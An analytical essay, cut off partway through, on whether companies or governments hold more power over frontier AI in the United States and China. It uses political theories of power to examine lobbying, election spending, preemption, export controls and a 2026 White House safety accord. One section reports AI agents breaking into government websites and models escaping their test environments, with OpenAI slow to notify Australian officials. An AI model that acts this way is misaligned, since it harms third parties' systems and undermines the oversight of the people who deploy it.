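# Corporate and Government Power over AI in the United States and China

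## What it means to hold power over AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The United States and China dominate it. In May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the linked chips that train and run these models, and China had about 15 percent, according to Adam Segal's essay *The AI Balance of Power* for the Council on Foreign Relations. Companies do most of the building in both countries. Governments write the laws these companies must follow, buy their products, and can sometimes stop a product from reaching its users.

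Observers disagree about whether companies or governments have more real power over AI. Some hold that American companies set the direction and the US government follows, others that the government can overrule the companies whenever it chooses. On China, a common view is that the Communist Party directs the companies, though some scholars think the companies have more influence than their public deference suggests. Others see state and corporate power merging in both countries, or think competition leaves neither companies nor governments much choice. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "power" means, which political scientists have debated since the 1950s.

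### Dahl's measure

In 1957 Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, proposed a definition that most later writers either use or attack. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, began with a man on a street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right. The drivers do keep right, but they would have done so anyway, so he has no power over them. A policeman who sends traffic left or right when it would normally go straight ahead does have power. Dahl therefore wrote the amount of power, M, as a difference between two probabilities:

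M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the chance that B does something if A acts, and p₂ is the chance that B does it if A does not act. Dahl supposed that a student had a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance if Dahl threatened to fail him. Dahl's power over the student's reading was then 0.98. A value of zero means A's action makes no difference, and a negative value means it makes B less likely to do the thing A wants.

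The same request can give a regulator power over one decision but not another. In a hypothetical case, a regulator asks a lab, meaning a company that develops frontier models, to delay a release. If the chance of a delay is 0.9 with the request and 0.1 without it, the regulator's power over the timing is the difference, 0.8. If the chance that the lab builds the model at all is 0.99 with or without the request, the regulator's power over that decision is zero.

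Dahl called the range of responses that A can affect the *scope* of A's power, and thought that we learn very little from a claim about power that omits its scope. He distinguished scope from the *base* of power, the resources A can draw on, and from the *means*, such as threats and promises. A company's market value and a statute that allows fines are both bases. Bases are easy to count, which is probably why people rely on them so heavily in public arguments about AI, but they measure power only to the extent that we can infer from them how others will respond.

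Dahl also did not find a way to add up power over different things. He could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought no one could say who had more power without first deciding to treat the two cases as comparable. The same problem arises when comparing companies with governments. The political analyst Ian Bremmer writes, in a passage that Segal quotes, that technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, but one still has to ask which decisions they control.

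Judging who holds power also requires knowing who proposed a policy first. Dahl imagined a corporation where everyone immediately obeys the policies the president announces, but an investigator finds that the head of sales proposed all of them. Similarly, a government plan for AI may repeat what companies had already asked for, and a company's strategy may repeat an earlier government plan.

### Power that leaves no visible decision

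Dahl applied his ideas in *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. He traced decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and found that different people prevailed in each. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected that he had looked only at issues that came up for decision, when people can also hold power by keeping an issue from coming up. Their *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) described how dominant values and accepted procedures confine decisions to "safe" subjects. One example came from a study of a small town where school administrators had real grievances. They knew that the town's leaders held rural values and settled everything by unanimous vote, so they kept quiet, and there was no request for anyone to overrule.

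In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes argued that the powerful may shape what other people want, so that no grievance forms. If companies or a ruling party persuade officials and voters that they benefit from faster AI development, an observer will see only agreement. This kind of power is hard to identify in practice because agreement produced by manipulation looks much like honest agreement.

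These criticisms are often taught as refutations of Dahl, which Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* is a misreading of the dispute. Bachrach and Baratz attacked one of six practical measures of power that Dahl used in New Haven, and never cited his 1957 article. Baldwin seems right that Dahl's abstract definition still holds, since agenda control and persuasion both change what people would otherwise do. But applying it requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, which agenda control makes very hard.

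Charles Lindblom argued that companies in a capitalist economy make the final decisions about where capital goes, so politicians have to pay attention to them (summarized in Farrell and Newman, 2016, *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power*). This is structural power, the influence you have when others depend on you, without having to ask for anything. A government that drops a proposed tax because it fears losing data centers has responded to structural power even if no company lobbied. Scholars contrast it with instrumental power, which covers lobbying, campaign donations and placing allies in public office.

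Some theorists deny that this is power. Keith Dowding argued that capitalists are "systematically lucky" because elected politicians need growth, so capitalists get much of what they want without acting. His test for power is whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) replies that capitalists constrain politicians just by going about their normal business, and that "luck" is a poor name for a match between interests and outcomes that persists for decades. It also points to Scandinavia, where political choices have produced a different distribution of income and welfare under the same economic system. The reply is persuasive about the word "luck", but Dowding's test is still useful.

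Structural power has limits. Babic, Huijzer and colleagues (2022), in *How does business power operate?*, studied a 2018 Dutch government plan to abolish a dividend tax. The plan would have benefited several large multinationals, but it collapsed before it took effect. States and large companies also depend on each other. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, notes that states need these companies for growth, while the companies need access to markets that states regulate. The United States could not let its biggest banks fail in the financial crisis, yet those banks made most of their money in the American market and depended on the goodwill of American authorities.

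Lindblom's argument fits China less well. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, his book *Politics and Markets* contrasted market democracies, which settle conflicting interests by bargaining, with communist regimes whose rulers claim to serve an ultimate harmony of interests. China today has large private companies and private investors, but the state also directs a good deal of capital. The more capital the state directs, the less a private company can hurt it by withholding investment.

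### Why open conflicts are the best evidence

Anticipatory compliance means doing what a stronger party wants before it gives an order. If the lab in the hypothetical regulator example has learned to delay any release the regulator would dislike, the chance of a delay is now 0.9 whether or not the regulator asks. Dahl's subtraction then gives zero, although the regulator gets its way more easily than before. The measure should instead compare what the lab does when the regulator wants a delay with what it does when the regulator wants no delay. Baldwin recounts that Dahl made a similar change in 1976, when he revised his definition to refer to A's preferences. This made it easier to account for anticipated reactions, but preferences are harder to observe than requests.

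Someone who is always obeyed may also have little power. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority already likes. Every bill passes, but the president has no power over Congress. Dahl worried similarly about the "chameleon", a senator who takes no position in advance and always votes as he guesses the majority will. Dahl's own method would rank this senator among the most influential. For the same reason, a company that guesses where policy is heading and announces that direction as its own strategy would look like a leader.

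When a company and a government agree, the company may have given way in advance, the government may have asked only for what it could get, or they may want the same thing. An open conflict leaves fewer possible explanations, because both parties have declared different aims and outsiders can see which one gives way and what that party loses by doing so. It also provides the test Dowding calls for, since one party has challenged the other's interests.

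In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon and the American AI lab Anthropic fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts. Bachrach and Baratz define power as obtaining compliance through a threat, and say that a party that has to carry out the threat has moved from power to force. By that definition, the designation shows that the Pentagon could hurt Anthropic, and suggests that the prospect of harm had not been enough to make the company comply. Segal thinks the Pentagon also meant to intimidate other technology companies. If it succeeded, those companies would comply in advance, and little of their compliance would be visible.

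Open conflicts are an unrepresentative sample, however. A side that expects to lose usually gives in early, so public disputes tend to be those in which each side thought it could win or one misjudged the other. They also reveal nothing about subjects that nobody raised. These problems are worse in China, where companies seldom publicly defy the party-state (the Communist Party and the government it leads).

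### Blocking and directing

An actor has blocking power if it can stop or delay something another actor wants to do, and directing power if it can decide what gets built and for what purpose. Dahl's rough test of influence in New Haven counted vetoes together with successful initiatives, but for AI the two should be treated separately. The hypothetical regulator has blocking power over a release date but may have no directing power. To direct a lab's work, an actor needs enough technical knowledge to specify what it wants and some control over the researchers, the money or the compute (the chips and data centers used to train and run models).

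Structural power mostly lets companies block policies. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, political scientists quoted by Babic and colleagues, argued that the threat of disinvestment can rule out some policies but "cannot tell governments what to do". To get the policies they want, companies need lobbying and other instrumental means. The American state is in a similar position. *China's AI Policies* (Jernite, Chen and colleagues), a draft comparison of the two countries that covers events up to mid-2026, concludes that the federal government influences AI largely by choosing whether to amplify or interrupt the leading companies' reach.

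The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A customer who rejects every version of a product except one has in effect chosen the design, and a regulator who can block a release until a lab makes particular changes has begun to direct the lab's work.

### The actors in the United States

The leading American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They train and run their models on chips from Nvidia and on chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. Many of the data centers belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together had about 63 percent of the world cloud market at the end of 2024. These cloud companies also invest in labs. According to Jernite and colleagues, they often pay with cloud credits or computing capacity instead of cash, which ties the lab to the investor's data centers. In June 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion and Anthropic $965 billion, and both were still privately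 held. The ten largest companies on the US stock market, all technology companies with major interests in AI, accounted for 34 percent of its total value, so a collapse in AI shares would hurt many savers who have never bought an AI product.

The president and the White House set policy through executive orders and appointments. The Commerce Department administers export controls, and the Defense Department buys AI systems for the military. The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection and competition law, and has reviewed the cloud companies' partnerships with AI labs. Congress writes statutes and budgets, the states pass their own AI laws, and the courts can overturn the actions of any of these bodies. Federal agencies are also large cloud customers. The major ones committed roughly $7 billion to cloud contracts in fiscal year 2022, and much federal cloud spending goes to the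 same few companies.

### The actors in China

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu develop models and rent out computing capacity. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI are younger companies that concentrate on models. Huawei sells cloud services and designs AI chips, Cambricon designs chips, and SMIC manufactures them. Private investors finance many of these companies, and state vehicles such as the National AI Industry Investment Fund also invest. The Chinese market is less concentrated than the American one. Jernite and colleagues roughly calculate that the main companies with AI interests, excluding Huawei, make up about 23 percent of the value of Chinese listed shares, against 38 percent on a similar count for the United States. They also found 15 Chinese organizations that had released an original open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) with at least 250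 billion parameters since the start of 2025. They found four American ones, though their count leaves out labs that keep such models closed.

The top leadership of China's Communist Party, the Politburo and its Standing Committee, sets priorities. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns them into policy. In March 2026 the national legislature approved a Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 that binds government bodies across the country. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and public AI services. Another body, SASAC, oversees the state's holdings in state-owned enterprises and influences those companies as a shareholder would. Local governments have their own SASACs. Many companies also have an internal Communist Party committee.

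### Divisions within each side

"Corporations" and "the government" are shorthand for all these actors, who often want different things. A chip company gains from exports that a lab may want to stop because the buyers include the lab's foreign rivals. A cloud company may own part of a lab whose models compete with its own. Employees sometimes oppose their managers, as in 2018, when Google staff pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that the scarcity of AI talent gives researchers this kind of bargaining power, but concedes that they seem to have used it less in recent years.

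Governments are not uniform either. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, American forces were using the company's Claude model to support operations in Iran, so the military was penalizing a supplier it still relied on. In China, the state cracked down on the largest technology companies in the early 2020s, but state funds now invest in AI developers. Segal has little doubt that the Party is in command but accepts that its interests and the companies' do not always coincide.

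Dahl's formula applies to an individual, an office or a whole government, but the answer can depend on which level is chosen. Suppose the Commerce Department sides with a chip company on export rules, and a lab and its allies in Congress lose. An observer could call that a victory for government or for business, but either label would be incomplete because both groups had winners and losers.

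## The case that companies hold the upper hand in the United States

The best-known version of this case comes from Ian Bremmer, who argued that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical actors alongside states. He called the result a "technopolar" world. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, Bremmer (2021) says he never thought this about oil companies or banks, because they operate in physical territory where some government can regulate them. A technology company instead builds its own digital space, where it writes the rules, designs the algorithms and owns the data.

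Bremmer's main example was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed a sitting president from their platforms, and Amazon and Apple cut off the social network Parler, while in his view Congress, the executive and the courts all failed to act. His other example was the SolarWinds hack, in which foreign spies entered American government networks without the government noticing. He credited Microsoft with discovering it, though another private company, the security firm FireEye, detected it first.

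The argument fits frontier AI less well than it fits social media. AI models run on chips in data centers that need land, permits and a lot of electricity, so AI companies resemble Bremmer's oil companies more than Facebook does. People who think AI companies have the upper hand therefore tend to rely less on digital sovereignty and more on what the companies own, what they know and what they spend on politics.

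### Starlink and Crimea

In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer later described how Elon Musk's SpaceX kept Ukraine online with its Starlink satellites after Russia invaded in 2022. Months into the war, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a submarine drone attack on Russian naval forces. Musk refused because he feared escalation, and Bremmer writes that even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

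Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that he had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea to stop the attack. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. Isaacson accepted the correction, saying that the Ukrainians had assumed Starlink worked in Crimea and asked Musk to enable it when they learned that it did not. Musk also said that US sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without the American government's approval, and that he would have turned the service on if President Biden had ordered him to. If his account is right, Musk overruled Ukraine's government, but the US government never tested whether he would obey it.

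A less famous episode may be better evidence for Bremmer's view. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered Starlink shut down over parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that Ukrainian troops had lost their connections. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. By June 2023 the Pentagon had signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. The contract gave the US government a formal say over the service, but the government still had to buy it from the company whose discretion over it had caused concern.

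### Compute and talent

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, about five times the $143.2 billion the Pentagon requested from Congress for research, development and testing in fiscal year 2025. Amazon planned about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*.

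The two figures measure different things: capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment, and in Amazon's case also for warehouses, while the Pentagon's figure covers research on everything from missiles to medicine. The Pentagon's whole budget request that year, about $850 billion, was larger than the companies' combined plans. But private money still exceeds federal money in a narrower comparison by Segal, who cites roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025 and more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. He contrasts this with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where public money drove the discoveries.

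Companies also own a growing share of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated that this share rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, although their data covered only a minority of clusters. Most researchers who know how to use these clusters work for companies too. Stanford University's AI Index found that about 71 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41 percent in 2011. It also attributed nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry.

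These are bases of power in Dahl's sense, and the government depends on companies for them. If federal officials wanted a frontier model with different abilities or a different purpose, no public laboratory could train one quickly at the necessary scale, so officials would have to persuade, pay or compel one of a handful of companies. Congress could change this, since the federal government spends around $7 trillion a year and has financed very large technical projects before. So far it has chosen not to, and the companies decide what to train and when.

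### What the companies know

An agency regulating a model needs to know what the model can do. Most of that information comes from the company that developed it, which chooses the tests, sees the results first and decides what to publish. Segal thinks governments may therefore be unprepared for sudden breakthroughs or unaware of weaknesses that affect many systems at once. He also thinks companies could set technical and safety standards early enough to constrain later regulation.

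In 2026, an AI company knew about a breach of a government system for several weeks before the government did, according to the opinion essay *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). An OpenAI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) broke into the website of Australia's public health insurance system in June. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but did not notify Australian officials until September 10, when it wrote to a public mailbox. The list of incidents that it published a few days afterward did not include the case.

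Another case from the same essay complicates the argument. OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and OpenAI did not notice. Transluce, an independent research lab, found the intrusions. Companies know more than regulators about their models, but they can still miss important things their models do. Skilled outsiders can find some of these, so the government's disadvantage probably comes partly from employing so few people with those skills.

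### Lobbying

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double its earlier spending, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, both close to their usual level. These figures come from *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. In the second quarter, Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia (Stan 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent the most of the large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

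These are small sums for companies of this size. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put the total for eleven technology and AI companies and their trade associations at $20 million from January to March. A full year at that rate would come to about one ten-thousandth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest. Low spending could mean that lobbying achieves little, or that officials already listen to these companies for other reasons. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the nonprofit watchdog POGO, connects the third-quarter spike to criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation, which suggests that the companies were at least partly on the defensive.

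### The 2026 midterm elections

Much larger amounts went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

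The companies backed opposing groups. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules that override state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that the money not go to elections. A smaller conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, mostly backed Republican Senate candidates.

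The table lists some of the races they spent money on, with figures from Stan and from Molly White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
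| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout won the primary and lost the general election |

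The New York primary was the most expensive fight. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law, and defeating him would have warned other legislators against doing the same. Leading the Future spent money to defeat him, and he finished second. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

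After the primaries the networks became cautious. By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The high win rate this strategy produces is weak evidence of influence, for the same reason that Dahl distrusted the record of a senator who always votes with the expected majority. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs won every race in which their candidate was safe, but most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

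White's most striking figures should be read with care because they combine the crypto and AI industries. Crypto or AI groups backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called, spending $74.7 million on those losses. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in one Ohio Senate race. The AI groups spent much less on losing sides in contested general elections, and some of their money went to the winning side, as in Colorado.

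A super PAC can also influence lawmakers without spending anything, if they fear that it will fund their opponents. According to White, the crypto network Fairshake relied heavily on this fear for its leverage, and has less leverage since losing in Ohio. Leading the Future has the same problem, and ended the cycle with just over $20 million left. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. On election night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress.

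### Preemption as a test of influence

Leading the Future's central demand is preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Companies complain that fifty different sets of rules would be costly to follow. Their critics reply that Congress has passed no strong rules of its own, so preemption would leave very little regulation in place. The demand is a good test of what corporate influence can achieve because it is public and specific, and the state laws it would remove are easy to identify.

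In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's large tax and spending bill. Senate leaders rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Common Dreams reported that Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium that September. In December congressional leaders dropped an attempt to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill.

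Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as protecting innovation from the costs of varying state laws, which is very close to how the companies put it. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, had championed the order. But an executive order cannot override a state law, which only Congress or a court can do.

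The states continued to legislate. California had passed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. About a week after Trump's order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois had banned the use of AI to provide therapy in August 2025.

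Companies shaped these laws even though they did not stop them. California's governor vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and SB 53 was the milder replacement. New York's governor negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law and cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported SB 53, so that law was not a defeat for the whole industry.

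Congress had still not passed preemption by the autumn of 2026, but it was considering several approaches to frontier AI. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the advocacy group ARI, urged the administration to release its framework for reviewing models so that lawmakers could use it. At the end of the month, according to Görgen, Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader, John Thune. In October, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft would allow the government to block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main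 bill already before Congress, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption language. The new Democratic majorities take office in January 2027, which probably makes a broad preemption law less likely.

The companies have therefore done better with the president than with Congress. One plausible reason is that a recorded vote exposes each senator to criticism from voters and from state officials in their own party, whereas an executive order needs only one person's agreement. Congress has also not passed a demanding federal AI law, and that inaction is often enough for a company that wants light regulation.

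### The agreement of September 29, 2026

At a White House lunch on September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The signing followed a series of incidents in which models had reached outside their test environments and entered other organizations' systems, including four reported by Anthropic.

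Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into outside systems.
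2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The external auditor is the only one of the four from outside the company, and the company hires it. Görgen points out that the auditor's report goes to the company's directors and not to any public authority. The accord contains no fines, no license the government could withdraw, and no procedure for deciding whether a company has broken its promise. Trump called it "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes him comparing it to a constitution. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences"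 for companies that break the agreement but did not specify them.

The Federal Trade Commission may be able to penalize broken safety promises indirectly, through the consumer protection powers it has long used against companies that break their published privacy promises. This would be difficult with language as general as the accord's, and it would depend on an agency whose leaders the president appoints.

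The administration presented the lack of regulation as a deliberate choice. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been planning their own standards body since July, and Altman told OpenAI employees that the labs would have to create it without the government.

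The accord may have changed little at the large labs, which already had internal safety teams and had given outside evaluators access to some models, though the board committee and regular external audit could be new obligations for some signatories. The accord also did not give every company what it wanted. Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". According to the text, laws may eventually make sense. A few days later, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The accord is good evidence that the companies avoided binding federal rules when their own failures had created a strong argument for them, but weaker evidence that they could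 have refused if the president had demanded more.

### Gilens and Page

One industry over two years is a small sample. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page looked for a general pattern in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which readers often summarize as proof that the United States is an oligarchy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a specific change in national policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which of 43 major interest groups and industries supported or opposed it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

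Each of the three measures predicts policy when taken separately. In a statistical model that includes all three, going from the lowest to the highest level of support among affluent citizens raised the estimated chance of adoption by 76 percentage points, with the other measures held constant. The same change in support among interest groups raised it by 56 points. For the average citizen, the increase was 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Business groups, whose positions tended to run slightly against the average citizen's, had a larger effect than mass-membership groups such as unions.

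The main difficulty is separating the influence of affluent and average citizens, because they want similar things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 issues. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Gilens and Page's model also explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so most of what decides whether a policy passes is not in the model.

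Gilens and Page had recognized this overlap. They argued that average citizens often get the policies they favor, but only because wealthier citizens favor them too. If the two groups rarely disagree, the data cannot settle whether this is true, and the critics' 53 percent is weak evidence of oligarchy. The finding about interest groups is less vulnerable to this criticism because it does not depend on comparing two groups of voters who mostly agree. It is also more relevant to AI, since the study's "economic elites" earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars and are poor proxies for Musk or Andreessen.

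The government is also more likely to leave policy unchanged than to change it. It adopted new policies only about 45 percent of the time when four in five affluent Americans supported them, and about 18 percent of the time when one in five did. This gives an industry an advantage when it wants to prevent regulation, but not when it needs a new law, such as a preemption statute.

### The fights that companies lost

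Open conflicts are the best available evidence of who holds the upper hand, and companies have lost several important ones. They lost a Senate vote 99 to 1. California and New York passed laws that OpenAI's allies had spent heavily to prevent or override, and the super PACs' largest investment in a general election failed. The federal government has also overruled a leading lab directly. In June 2026, a Commerce Department export-control directive restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

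Defenders of the company-led view can answer that most of these fights were over conditions peripheral to the companies' core business. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents, but developers write the plan themselves and decide what to build. Neither the Senate vote nor the midterms changed any lab's training schedule or redirected any of the $740 billion. Several of the defeats were also defeats of one company by another, since Anthropic helped fund the campaign against Leading the Future's goals.

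The reply works well for directing power, since no episode in 2025 or 2026 described here shows an American official choosing the size, purpose or abilities of a commercial frontier model. It works less well for data centers, because a company whose neighbors keep voting against its buildings may eventually have to train smaller models or train elsewhere. It does not address the export-control directive at all, because access to a finished model is central to a lab's business and the company could not prevent the order.

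## The case that the US government has the last word

People who hold this view usually start from jurisdiction. The leading American labs have their headquarters, most of their researchers and many of their data centers in the United States, where federal agencies can fine them and prosecutors can charge their executives. Officials can stop a lab from selling a product without matching its research or spending. On this view, companies make most decisions about AI because the government allows them to, and people notice that permission only when officials withdraw it.

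The argument relies heavily on emergencies. In 1922 the German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, the moment when ordinary rules stop applying. By that definition, a government that can shut down a model in one evening is sovereign over the labs, even if it leaves them alone for years. But the definition is of little use for understanding those years, when someone else decides what to build.

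### Four tools

Export controls are the tool the government has used most in AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require companies to get a license before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad, and can refuse to grant one. Until 2026, BIS used this power in AI almost entirely on chips. A Biden administration rule briefly extended it to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

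The Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law, comes closest to letting the government direct companies. The president can use it to make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other orders, and to demand information about an industry. In 2023 President Biden used the power to demand information to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, but Trump revoked that requirement when he returned to office. In February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, the Pentagon threatened to use the act against the company but blacklisted it instead. It is unclear whether the government can use the act to force a company to make something it does not already sell, such as a model retrained to drop its restrictions.

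Procurement is a milder form of pressure. On June 5, 2026, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government is a significant customer for many of these developers, but they earn most of their money elsewhere. The Pentagon had cut off Anthropic months earlier, yet in June the company was worth more than OpenAI.

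The government can also review foreign investments in American companies through an interagency committee, CFIUS, and the president can block or undo a deal that threatens national security. In 2018 Trump blocked Broadcom, a chip company then based in Singapore, from buying Qualcomm. This power gives officials some leverage over labs that take money from foreign state funds, as several have from the Gulf, but almost none over a lab with only American investors.

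### The forecast of a government AI project

Some people expected the government to go much further. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no startup could handle superintelligence, and officials would agree once they understood its military value. The government might do this without buying the labs, by contracting with them as the Pentagon does with Lockheed Martin, or by forming a joint venture with them and the cloud companies.

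By December 2026 no such project existed. The labs still competed and raised private money, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Aschenbrenner's dates have not passed, and he was right that officials would come to see frontier models as military assets. In June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). But so far officials have concentrated on who may use finished models and have left the research to the companies.

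### The executive order of June 2

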